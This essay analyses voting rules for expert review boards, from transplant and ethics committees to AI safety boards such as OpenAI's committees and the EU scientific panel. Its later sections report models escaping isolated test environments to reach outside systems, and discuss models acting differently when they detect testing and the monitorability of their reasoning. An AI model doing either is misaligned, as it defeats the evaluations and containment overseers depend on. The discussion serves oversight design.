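Regional boards are still a useful comparison for heart transplants. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* describes them as deciding by majority, with chairs who have a role in resolving ties. If one of six reviewers has no idea how to vote, a random vote can turn a three to two majority into a tie, which brings in the chair. The liver board treats a three to two split as a refusal, so nobody needs to break it.

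The heart study also shows that a board's vote can come too late to matter. More than a quarter of patients with exception requests received a heart before their regional board had received the application. In all, 115 people received transplants although the boards eventually denied their requests, and more than 7,000 other possible recipients were passed over in the process. A more careful vote would have changed those cases only if it had also come sooner.

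### Which of these effects have been measured?

The liver board's records cover approvals, delays and transplants. *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report* (Foutz, 2022) compares two years under the regional boards with two years under the national one. Decisions became faster under the national board, and the approval rate for first requests fell. From February 2020 to February 2022, reviewers approved 88% of first requests for adults with liver cancer, 64% for adults with other conditions and 72% for children.

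Approvals may have fallen because the new reviewers saw a larger share of difficult cases, rather than because they were stricter. A computer now approves many requests that meet set criteria. These automatic approvals rose from 20% to 32% of first requests, and from 26% to 69% of extensions, which a patient needs every 90 days. The covid pandemic and a new system for distributing livers also overlapped with almost all of the later period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the voting rule.

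Some evidence suggests that reviewers respond to the facts. UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, summarises a study of 4,179 liver cancer requests between July 2022 and July 2024 that were not approved automatically. Reviewers approved 84% of them. Patients whose requests they denied had more and larger tumours on average, and nearly three times the level of a protein that can indicate aggressive cancer. This pattern would be expected if the votes carried information, but it doesn't show how many decisions were right.

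The calculation with an accuracy of 0.8 doesn't fit the board's 84% approval rate well, because it would have the board approve only 74% of requests even if all of them were sound. The reviewers may be more accurate, lean towards yes, or agree more often than independent reviewers would because they read the same form and follow the same guidance. If they voted independently and were equally likely to approve every request, each would have to vote yes about 85% of the time.

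The harm from uninformed votes on all of these boards is therefore inferred from theory. Foutz's report tracks requests, outcomes and waiting times, but not how well each reviewer understood a case or how often reviewers asked for reassignment. For IRBs, the rule determines how an abstention affects the count, but the figures for how much an abstention lowers accuracy come from a hypothetical board.

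The effect of the four-of-five rule is hard to measure. At the June 2025 meeting, members asked for data on how many more requests would have passed if three approvals had been enough. But under the 2020 guidelines, voting closes as soon as the remaining votes can't change the outcome, so two denials end it. If reviewers vote in random order, only 40% of the requests that would have ended three to two reach a third approval before the second denial. A count of denied requests with three approvals would miss the other 60%.

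## Do AI safety boards face the same problem?

Some AI developers, and the European Union, now have boards that review new AI models. The most capable models, called frontier models, can write software, operate other programs and work for long periods without supervision. A board may have to judge whether one of them could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a bank's computers. Some members may be AI specialists while others come from law or business, and the company that built the model knows more about it than any of them.

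That sounds like the heart-drug board, but there seems to be no published study of how AI safety board members vote. So applying the research on forced voting to them is an inference, and it depends on what each board can do, who sits on it and where it gets its evidence.

### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of the company's own safety leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees those decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

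OpenAI explains that the advisory group can recommend releasing a model, or ask for stronger protections or further evaluation. So a member who can't tell whether a model is safe can argue for more tests, much as a member of an ethics committee can argue for postponing a study.

The Safety and Security Committee has gained power since OpenAI (2024) announced it. At first, it included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board. It later became an independent committee under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI says that company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major new models, and that it can delay a release until they address its concerns. Fortune (2025) describes it as a panel of four that can halt a release.

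The three members named with Kolter were retired general Paul Nakasone, former top Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. If the original four are still on it, the committee has five members, two of them AI researchers.

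According to a footnote to Christiano's appointment, he will recuse himself, as a Senior Technical Advisor, from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Senior Technical Advisor is his government title, so the recusal presumably covers his government work. If it also applied to the committee, it would exclude one of the two AI researchers from nearly all of its work.

The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. Under a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The same restriction covers the committee's decisions. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the charity's directors,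 including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board.

This comes close to writing the assumption of a common interest into a company's legal documents, but it can't guarantee that members agree. The mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and a delay can postpone those benefits as well as prevent harm. Two members who care only about that mission could still differ over how much risk to accept.

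### What happens if a member of the committee abstains?

OpenAI has announced that its safety committee can delay a release, but not how many votes a delay requires. There seems to be no public rule on abstention either. The effect of abstaining could depend on how the chair words the question.

Suppose the committee has five members and uses a members-present rule. Two members want to delay a model's release, one wants to go ahead with it, and two abstain because they can't decide.

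| Question | Yes votes | Yes votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we delay the release? | 2 | 3 | the release goes ahead |
| May the release go ahead? | 1 | 3 | the release has to wait |

The members hold the same opinions in both rows. Under a votes-cast rule, the two who want a delay would win either way.

A power to delay a release suggests that the board votes on whether to stop it. But *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign group Not For Private Gain, describes the charity as having approval rights over safety decisions, which sounds more like a vote on whether to approve it. An abstention on an American ethics committee counts against the applicant, but it can count in the applicant's favour on a board that has to vote to stop something.

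### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's panel has far more specialists and less power. It advises the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, and its main formal power is to send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk. The office can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or request safety measures (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), but it can also close the alert without acting.

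The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June. It lists their fields, which include testing what models can do, cyberattacks and measuring computing power, so a specialist in one may know little about another.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel of 60. Abstaining or not replying therefore has the same effect as voting against the alert.

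The table shows how much this could matter if a model is dangerous and each voting member has an 80% chance of recognising the danger, independently of the others.

| Members who don't vote | Yes votes needed | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 of 60 | almost 100% |
| 20 | 31 of 40 | 73% |
| 25 | 31 of 35 | 14% |

If the 20 members in the second row voted by coin toss instead of abstaining, the panel would issue the alert more than 99% of the time. It would also hardly ever issue a false alert, because the 40 informed members would outweigh the random votes. In a panel this large, some guessing therefore does less harm than many abstentions.

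The regulation also leaves some experts better informed than others. The member acting as rapporteur needs the support of at least a third of the panel to request documents from a developer, and the AI Office can still refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the members assigned to help, normally two, may see the documents. Up to 57 members might then have to vote on an alert without reading the most important evidence for it.

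On the heart-drug board, the lawyer can defer to the cardiologist by abstaining. Here, members who haven't read the documents can defer only by voting the same way as the rapporteur, because if they all abstained, the three who have read them could supply only three of the 31 votes.

Silence might instead help a proposal pass under some procedures. The regulation lets the panel adopt rules for voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. It doesn't specify whether the panel could issue an alert this way. It leaves the details to the panel's rules of procedure, which the panel has to publish.

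### Board committees under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Each company is to have an independent board committee that receives reports from an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties (Mondaq, *Trump's AI Accord*).

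The committees are still at an early stage. The companies have agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have their committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The published commitments don't give these committees a voting rule or an express power to stop a release. They require the committees to be independent, but contain nothing about technical knowledge. Independence and knowledge can conflict, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them. The EU's experts may not be employees or contractors of an AI provider during their term, but they may have been before it. A stricter rule might exclude people like Christiano, just as recusal could exclude the cardiologist who once advised the drug maker.

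| Body | Power | Members | Main evidence | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | advises company leaders | company safety leaders | the company's own work | no public rule apparent |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | can delay a release | directors, including AI researchers | briefings by company leaders | no public rule apparent |
| EU scientific panel | can alert the AI Office | 60 independent experts | members' research and hearings; company documents for a few | counts against an alert |
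| Committees under the accord | oversee safety controls | independent directors | internal teams and an outside auditor | no rule in the published commitments |

### When the board isn't told

A voting rule doesn't help if nobody tells the board there is something to decide. OpenAI's earlier board apparently learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT, according to former director Helen Toner's account, as reported in DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). The directors did not vote on the release, so being able to abstain would have made no difference.

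In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it, as the journalist Scott Nover recounts. Employees and Microsoft, the company's lead investor, pressed the board to take him back. He returned, and most of the directors resigned. So the board lacked information and also had less power than its formal rights suggested.

The current committee gets briefings on major releases, which should prevent a repeat of the ChatGPT episode. But the briefings come from company leaders, who may also help decide which releases count as major. The committee's votes don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how often it has disagreed with those leaders.

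The people who prepare much of the evidence also have less time. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), OpenAI's research chief told staff in a July 2026 memo that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. The same memo moved the safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI argued that this would give the teams an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. The change might do that, but it also means that a manager with an interest in research progress oversees the people who look for reasons to slow it.

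Employees can also give a board information. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed published an open letter to its directors, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, a board loses a check on its official briefings if staff think it is risky to speak openly.

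### Why specialists can't fully assess a frontier model

The cardiologist on the heart-drug board can draw on decades of experience with similar drugs. AI specialists have less relevant experience, because each new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

A test can't measure how far a model's abilities exceed its hardest task. If that task would take a skilled person a day, a perfect score shows that the model can do a day's work, but not whether it could do a month's. Two models with very different abilities could both get full marks, and a board that saw only the scores would have no reason to treat them differently.

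A model might also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The board wants to know how the model will behave once millions of people use it, but the results show only how it behaved during the test. More tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises those too.

Developers can partly overcome this problem by looking at how a model reaches its answers. Many models write out intermediate steps, which people or other programs can check for signs of trouble. These checks work only as long as the written steps reflect what the model is really doing. How well they work is called the model's monitorability. In their letter, the dismissed researchers called on OpenAI to preserve monitorability, and OpenAI agreed that doing so would take a commitment from the whole industry. The EU's panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss monitorability and incidents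 in which developers had lost control of models.

Some of those incidents happened during safety testing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, OpenAI disclosed that models in cybersecurity evaluations had escaped from isolated environments and reached outside systems, and Anthropic reported similar cases. The developers did not foresee this, even though they had designed the environments.

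An AI developer knows more than the safety board, but it may not know what the board most needs to find out. A hospital that requests higher priority for a patient can usually answer a reviewer's question by examining the patient again, while the developer may have to reply that nobody knows the answer.

### A board with two specialists

If some members can judge a model better than others, the swing voter's curse applies to an AI board as it does to any other, but having two specialists makes it less severe. Suppose a board has two specialists, each with an accuracy of 0.9, and three other members, each with 0.6. Their signals are independent, release and delay are equally likely to be right, and a coin toss settles any tie.

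| Who votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the two specialists | 0.90 |
| the specialists and one other member | 0.92 |
| the specialists and two other members | 0.855 |
| all five | 0.88 |

Forced voting gives an accuracy of 0.88, slightly lower than if the specialists decided alone. On the earlier board, with one specialist and four such colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.79. A second specialist therefore removes most of the harm from forced voting.

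The board does best when exactly one non-expert votes and breaks ties between the specialists, like the lawyer on the board with two cardiologists. A second non-expert's vote does harm because it sometimes cancels the first or forces a tie when the specialists agree. The three non-experts would have to agree on which of them votes.

These accuracies are invented, and on a real committee, which members know the most would depend on the question. A retired general might judge the risk of a cyberattack better than a professor of machine learning, and a lawyer might be the first to notice that a promised safeguard has no legal force. If members like these abstained on every technical question, the committee would lose what they know, but if they voted on everything, they would sometimes be guessing.

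### A board on which nobody can judge

On some questions the specialists may be guessing too. Abstention then can't improve the board's accuracy, because there is nobody to defer to. If members vote at random, the board is right half the time whether one member votes or five do.

Non-experts may not realise this. If they vote with the specialists, assuming the specialists understand the model, the board could reach a unanimous decision that looks well informed but is no better than a coin toss. Specialists who care about their reputations may not want to correct that assumption.

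When nobody on the board can judge whether a model is safe, the harm depends on what happens if the board makes no decision. Suppose 10 in 100 models are unsafe, holding back a safe model does 1 unit of harm, and releasing an unsafe one does 20. Holding back all 100 models then does 90 units of harm, releasing them all does 200, and deciding by coin toss does 145 on average. If releasing an unsafe model does only 5 units of harm, holding back every model still does 90, but releasing them all does 50 and a coin toss averages 70.

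Random voting never has the lowest expected loss, because its expected loss is always halfway between those of the other two policies. A board should therefore choose in advance a default that suits the size of the risk, for cases where it can't judge a model. Forced voting can prevent that default from taking effect, since uninformed members must still produce a majority for something. If they could all abstain, the default would apply.

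### A board that relies on the developer

Company leaders brief OpenAI's committee. If every member believes a mistake in a briefing, extra votes can't correct it, just as they can't correct a mistake in the drug maker's file. An outside auditor could help, but less directly than it might seem.

Suppose the company's report and an auditor's each recommend the right decision 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the board tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, it is still right only 80% of the time. But it now knows when to be careful, because the reports agree 68% of the time and are right in 94% of those cases. In the remaining 32%, the board can hold the model back and ask for a third opinion. If that opinion is equally reliable and independent, following the majority raises the board's overall accuracy to about 90%.

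This benefit depends on having time for a third opinion, and short release cycles leave less time for one. It also depends on the auditor's errors being independent. An auditor who works from the company's own test results will repeat some of its mistakes.

Under the White House accord, auditors will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A model could pass this assessment and still be unsafe to release, because its controls can work as intended but miss a kind of danger that their designers hadn't thought of. Each company will hire its own auditor, and the accord sets no common standard for what auditors must test.

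In its October 2026 reply to the dismissed researchers, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to embedding them. If the assessors can run their own tests and report directly to the committee, they would give it a source of evidence other than its briefings.

### When the tests point the wrong way

In the cases so far, even the weakest members have been right at least half the time. If members are right less than half the time, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and a larger board is more likely to be wrong.

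Safety tests could have this effect if unsafe models pass them more often than safe ones. Imagine 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. The safe models don't detect the test, and 30 of them make clumsy mistakes that look alarming. The unsafe models usually detect it and behave safely, so only 10 look alarming. A member who trusts the test is right about 70 safe models and 10 unsafe ones, or 80 out of 200, which is an accuracy of 0.40.

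More generally, let *s* be the chance that a safe model passes and *d* the chance that the test catches an unsafe one. When safe and unsafe models are equally common, the test's accuracy is (*s* + *d*)/2. This is below one half only if *s* + *d* is less than 1, which means that unsafe models pass more often than safe ones. A test can miss most unsafe models and still be right more than half the time. None of the evidence above shows that real tests pass unsafe models more often than safe ones.

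If each member relies on a separate test of this kind, and the tests err independently, the board's accuracy falls as it grows.

| Members | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 0.15 |

If all the members rely on the same test, the board's accuracy stays at 0.40 however large it is. Sharing evidence is normally a weakness, but here it keeps accuracy from falling as the board grows.

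Random votes can even help. If two of the five members distrust the tests and toss coins, the board's accuracy rises from 0.32 to 0.39, compared with 0.35 if those two abstain. Forced voting would therefore do slightly better than abstention in this case, but only because the random votes reduce the influence of bad evidence.

Deferring to specialists can also make a board less accurate. Suppose one specialist relies on the misleading tests and has an accuracy of 0.40. Two other members ignore the tests and consider how honestly the company has reported problems in the past, which gives each of them an accuracy of 0.55. The board's accuracy is 0.40 if these two abstain and 0.50 if all three vote. The two members appear to know less than the specialist and have no obvious way to tell that they are better judges.

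If a board knew its tests were this misleading, it could do the opposite of what they indicated, and five members would then be right 68% of the time. To learn how misleading the tests were, the board would have to compare earlier results with how the models behaved after release. That comparison would leave out the models it had held back, and the next model might be better at recognising tests than any in the record.

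## Which voting rule suits a board whose members are unequally informed?

A board that doesn't want to force its members to vote can let them abstain, leave the decision to its expert, give some members more votes than others, or let members hand their votes to a colleague. The best choice depends on how much the members differ in accuracy and how sure the board can be of those differences.

Suppose the cardiologist on the heart-drug board has an accuracy of 0.9, the lawyer and the hospital manager 0.7 each, and the chaplain and the member of the public 0.6 each. Their signals are independent, and yes and no are equally likely to be right.

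| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| all five must vote, and their votes count equally | 0.844 |
| the chaplain and the member of the public abstain | 0.868 |
| the cardiologist decides alone | 0.900 |
| each vote has a weight based on the member's accuracy | 0.905 |

Requiring every member to vote and counting all votes equally is the worst of the rules compared, with about six more wrong decisions per 100 than the best rule. Letting the cardiologist decide alone closes most of that gap. Taking the other four members into account improves accuracy by only another half a percentage point.

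### How much should each vote count?

The best weights come from the same odds that a board can use to combine its members' evidence after a frank discussion. The odds of being right are 9 to 1 for the cardiologist, 7 to 3 for a member at 0.7 and 3 to 2 for a member at 0.6. If the other four members all disagree with the cardiologist, their combined odds are (7/3)² × (3/2)², or 12.25 to 1, which is higher than the cardiologist's 9 to 1. If the chaplain sides with the cardiologist, those two have combined odds of 13.5 to 1, and the other three have about 8 to 1.

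The board should therefore overrule the cardiologist only if all four others disagree. This happens on about 31 files in 1,000, and the four are right on 18 of them.

Votes add up rather than multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The best weight for a member with accuracy *p* is therefore

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the board chooses the option with the larger total weight. With natural logarithms, the weights here are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. A member who can only guess gets a weight of zero.

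Nitzan and Paroush proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that a rule of this kind is the best one for people who share a goal but differ in ability, provided their signals are independent and their accuracies are known. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same weights for independent members and then consider members whose choices depend on one another. For example, if the lawyer and the manager follow the same consultant, their two votes provide only one piece of evidence. The four non-experts together then have odds of only 5.25 to 1, so the board should never overrule the cardiologist.

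In practice, a small board doesn't need logarithms, because giving the cardiologist three votes and everyone else one leads to exactly the same decisions. Only seven weighted majority rules can be best for a panel of up to five members, and Karotkin, Nitzan and Paroush compare them in *The essential ranking of decision rules in small panels of experts*.

Giving specialists extra votes also helps the AI board with two specialists at 0.9 accuracy and three other members at 0.6. Forced voting with equal votes gives the board an accuracy of 0.88. Giving each specialist three votes raises this to 0.93, because the other three members then affect the result only when the specialists disagree. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) uses weights in the same ratio to illustrate that a group can be more accurate than its best member if weaker members' votes have a small weight.

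The weights also show when simpler rules are good enough. On a five-member board, equal votes are best if the two strongest members together don't outweigh the other three. When four members have an accuracy of 0.7, this holds if the fifth's accuracy is at most about 0.845. The cardiologist on the heart-drug board should decide alone only if their accuracy is above about 0.925.

On a five-member board, it is best for the two weakest members to abstain when the other three are strong and roughly equal. If three members are each right with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.896 when the weaker two abstain and 0.869 when everyone votes. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the general conditions under which a majority of everyone, or of only the most competent members, is best.

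### When the board is wrong about its expert

The rules that rely most on the cardiologist are also the most vulnerable if the board has misjudged the cardiologist. The next table covers two such cases, one in which the cardiologist's accuracy is really 0.7 and one in which the cardiologist shares the company's interest and votes yes on everything.

| Rule | Accuracy if the cardiologist is really at 0.7 | Unsound drugs approved if the cardiologist always votes yes |
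|---|---|---|
| equal forced votes | 0.78 | 44% |
| the two weakest abstain | 0.78 | 51% |
| three votes for the cardiologist | 0.74 | 82% |
| the cardiologist alone | 0.70 | 100% |

When the cardiologist is honest and right 90% of the time, all four rules approve between 10% and 16% of unsound drugs. A board that gives its expert extra votes therefore needs strict recusal rules and good evidence that the expert is right more than about 78% of the time, since equal votes do better below that level.

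A short record isn't enough to set a member's weight. A member whose accuracy is 0.7 has a 15% chance of getting at least nine files right out of ten, and someone who got all ten right would appear to deserve an infinite weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that if a group has to estimate accuracies from past results and assumes nothing about which accuracies are likely, no method of turning those results into a decision is best in every case.

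Many boards have no such record, because they never learn whether they were right. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who rate experts by how often they expect to agree with them. If the judge's accuracy is *j* and the expert's is *e*, they agree with probability

*je* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *e*).

An outside judge with an accuracy of 0.7 would agree with the cardiologist 66% of the time, the lawyer 58% and the chaplain 54%. These figures understate everyone's accuracy, but with weights based on them, the other four members can still overrule the cardiologist only if they all vote together. The method works only if the judge's mistakes are independent of the members'. If the judge and the chaplain both trust the company's summary, they will agree often, even when the summary is wrong.

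### What abstention can hide

A board can let members abstain without measuring anyone's accuracy, but members could then abstain to avoid work or blame. Like a yes vote, an abstention doesn't show whether the member has read the file. The board could make evasion harder, though not prevent it, by asking anyone who abstains to state which question they couldn't answer.

Abstention can also mean that too few people make the decision. If the members who abstain leave the room, the board may lose its quorum, and if they stay, a single vote may decide the outcome.

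Members also need to notice who is absent. If the cardiologist is away and the chaplain and the member of the public abstain as usual, the board's accuracy is 0.70. It is 0.74 if only one of those two abstains and 0.72 if all four remaining members vote. Requiring at least three votes would give some protection against an expert's bias or absence. On the heart-drug board, however, three equally weighted votes can reach an accuracy of at most 0.868, whereas the cardiologist voting alone would reach 0.900.

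### Handing a vote to a colleague

Delegation lets a member give her vote to a colleague, who then casts both votes. It is the central idea of liquid democracy, in which people can vote on each question themselves or give their vote to someone they trust. The German Pirate Party and some organisations that run on blockchains have used it.

On the heart-drug board, if the chaplain and the member of the public both delegate to the cardiologist, the cardiologist holds three of the five votes and accuracy is 0.900. If they abstained, it would be 0.868. Delegation still can't match the weighted rule's 0.905, because the board loses the opinion of each member who delegates.

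On the three-member board, delegation spares the lawyer and the chaplain from having to guess what the other will do. When the cardiologist's accuracy is 0.90 and the other two members' is 0.65 each, the lawyer could make the board less accurate by abstaining if the chaplain voted. If she delegates to the cardiologist instead, the cardiologist has two of the three votes, and the board's accuracy is 0.90 whatever the chaplain does. But this also means the chaplain can't correct a mistaken delegation. If the cardiologist's accuracy is 0.83 and the others' is 0.79 each, the lawyer's delegation cuts the board's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.83.

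Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, find something similar for larger groups. If at least one voter who wants the right outcome is well enough informed, the others can find the best pattern in two steps, by ruling out choices that never help. This method does not work for voting with abstention. But delegation also has bad equilibria, in which a few people collect too many votes. Voters who don't know one another's motives may also delegate to a partisan.

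*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compares delegation with abstention. In its model, everyone knows who the experts are and how accurate they are. Among the non-experts, each knows only her own accuracy, which may lie between 0.5 and the experts' level. If there are at least two non-experts, some equilibrium with delegation is better than having everyone vote. The same is not guaranteed for abstention, and in some cases having everyone vote is better than every equilibrium in which anyone abstains.

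Suppose a group has an odd number of members, one of whom is a non-expert whose signal is barely better than a coin toss. If everybody else votes, her vote matters only when the others are tied. Abstaining would then leave the decision to a coin toss, which is about as good as her own vote, but delegating to an expert would be better. Having everyone vote is therefore not an equilibrium when members can delegate. McLennan showed that the best pattern for a group with a common interest is always an equilibrium, so the best pattern here must involve some delegation.

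The guarantee requires some chance that a non-expert knows almost nothing. In a group with one expert and an odd number of members, delegation can't help if even the weakest non-expert meets the earlier condition for the lawyer and the chaplain to vote. If the expert's accuracy is 0.90, the weakest non-expert meets that condition with an accuracy above 0.75.

### Do people delegate too much?

Mooers and colleagues tested the theory with 300 people, mostly students, who tried to work out which of two boxes held a prize. Groups of five had one expert and groups of 15 had three. Experts' accuracy was 0.70, and the computer drew each non-expert's accuracy at random between 0.50 and 0.70. Non-experts could delegate in some rounds and abstain in others. The table shows what the theory predicted.

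| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under forced voting | 0.717 | 0.832 |
| Accuracy with delegation | 0.731 | 0.843 |
| Non-experts who should delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Accuracy with abstention | 0.724 | 0.849 |
| Non-experts who should abstain | 40% | 40% |

People abstained about as often as they should have, but they delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have. In groups of five, non-experts with an accuracy of 0.65 or more were almost as good as the expert, yet they delegated 37% of the time. Similarly accurate non-experts who could abstain rather than delegate abstained only 9% of the time.

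In the second experiment, participants weren't told how accurate anyone was. The 550 people, recruited online, watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether a small share of them was drifting left or right. They then chose whether to vote on the group's answer. In some groups they could delegate instead of voting, and in others they could abstain. The experts were those whose recent answers put them in the top fifth of their group. As on many ethics boards, members didn't find out after each decision whether the group had been right. Delegation was again much more common than abstention, and more than twice as common in groups of five.

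The rules differed little in accuracy, and in the box experiment none of the differences was statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled their data to simulate each experiment 100,000 times, and looked only at decisions on which two rules gave different answers.

| Experiment and group size | Simulations in which forced voting beat delegation | Simulations in which forced voting beat abstention |
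|---|---|---|
| boxes, 5 | 70% | 44% |
| boxes, 15 | 67% | 31% |
| dots, 5 | 87% | 58% |
| dots, 15 | 97% | 69% |
| dots, 125 | 95% | 48% |

Resampling can't add new evidence, so the 70% and 67% for the box experiment are only weak signs that delegation does harm. The dots experiment gives stronger evidence against delegation, but the experts there had only a small advantage. On the easier version of the task, they were right 63% of the time and the others 58%. If every expert and non-expert had exactly those accuracies, equal votes would be the best rule for a group of five. Participants believed the experts were right 71% of the time, which would have made delegation look more attractive than it was.

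Mooers and colleagues suspect that people who can delegate compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others may be delegating too. People deciding whether to abstain are more likely to consider who will still be voting.

Delegating too often does less harm when the expert is much more accurate than the other members. For a group of five in which the expert is right with probability 0.9 and the others with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, Mooers and colleagues calculate that delegation and abstention would each improve on forced voting by 14%. A board with a cardiologist that accurate could safely allow either, but a board whose members are about equally accurate would do better not to offer delegation.

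### A vote that the evidence is insufficient

None of these rules helps much if the file contains too little evidence. A board could add a third option to the ballot, "the evidence is insufficient". Choosing it would be a judgement about the file, whereas abstaining reflects the limits of a member's own knowledge. The lawyer might abstain because she can't interpret the heart-rhythm data. The cardiologist might understand the data perfectly and vote "insufficient" because the company followed its patients for only six weeks. The expert is often the best person to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

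The blank option on the Sydney ballots let people stay neutral, but a vote of "insufficient" should have consequences, which the board has to decide in advance. For example, it needs a rule for what happens if two members vote to approve the drug, one votes to refuse it and two vote "insufficient".

| How the board treats "insufficient" | Result |
|---|---|
| it ignores those votes | approved, 2 to 1 |
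| it counts them as votes against | refused, 3 to 2 |
| it needs three votes to approve or refuse, and otherwise asks for more evidence | the file goes back |

Without a rule, the chair could choose whichever reading gave the result he wanted. Refusal is reasonable when the applicant could easily have supplied the missing evidence, because it discourages applications with too little evidence. Delay makes sense if the evidence is already on its way, for example from a trial that is about to end. If the board doubts the applicant's evidence, it should order a further test by someone else.

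Being unsure isn't a good enough reason to vote "insufficient", because delaying a sound drug also does harm. Suppose approving an unsound drug does 4 units of harm and refusing a sound one does 1. If the drug is sound with probability *x*, approval does 4(1 − *x*) units of harm on average and refusal does *x*. A member who has to choose between them should approve if *x* is above 0.8.

Suppose a further test would settle the question, but its expense and delay would do a total of 0.5 units of harm. The test is worth ordering only if *x* is between 0.5 and 0.875. If the expense and delay did more than 0.8 units of harm, the test would never be worth ordering, however uncertain the members were. A less reliable test would be worth less.

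Members could also use this option to avoid an unpopular decision, or to block a proposal by asking for more evidence each time it came back. The board could require them to name the missing evidence and limit how often a proposal can go back for the same reason. These suggestions are judgements about good procedure, since none of the experiments described here offered this option.

### Choosing the default

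The default is what happens if the board can't reach a decision. If *u* is the probability that a proposal is unsound, *a* the harm of approving an unsound one and *r* the harm of refusing a sound one, the default should be refusal when

*ua* > (1 − *u*)*r*.

In the earlier AI example, 10 in 100 models were unsafe. The board should therefore hold a model back by default if releasing an unsafe model is more than nine times as harmful as holding back a safe one. Two boards with equally good members can need different defaults if they face different risks.

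The same reasoning determines how large a majority the board should require to approve a proposal. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) show in *Are qualified majority rules special?* that the best majority depends on how strongly the board should favour the status quo, how many members it has and how able they are. Suppose half of all proposals are sound, approving an unsound one is four times as bad as refusing a sound one, and the members judge independently and with equal accuracy.

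| Board | Smallest majority that should approve |
|---|---|
| five members at 0.7 | 4 to 1 |
| nine members at 0.7 | 6 to 3 |
| five members at 0.9 | 3 to 2 |

If each member is right with probability 0.7, a one-vote lead makes the odds that a proposal is sound 7 to 3, less than the 4 to 1 the board needs. A three-vote lead makes them nearly 13 to 1. The larger board also needs a three-vote lead, but three votes are a smaller share of its total.

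This works only if each vote adds evidence. If all nine members follow the same report from the applicant, and such reports are right 70% of the time, even a vote of 9 to 0 leaves the odds that they are right at 7 to 3. The board should then refuse the proposal or ask for independent evidence.

### Matching the rule to the board

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) brings together the conditions under which a simple majority, a larger majority, weighted votes or a single expert is best. It doesn't cover who supplies the evidence or how people use a right to abstain or delegate, which only experiments can show.

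| Condition | Suitable rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| one known expert, far better than the rest | extra votes for the expert if the record is good and there is no conflict of interest; otherwise a right to abstain | theorem for extra votes; experiment for abstention |
| members nearly equal | equal votes, with everyone voting | theorem; experiments in which near-equals deferred too much |
| no expert on the question | an "insufficient evidence" option, with a default that avoids the worse error | theorem for the default; judgement for the option |
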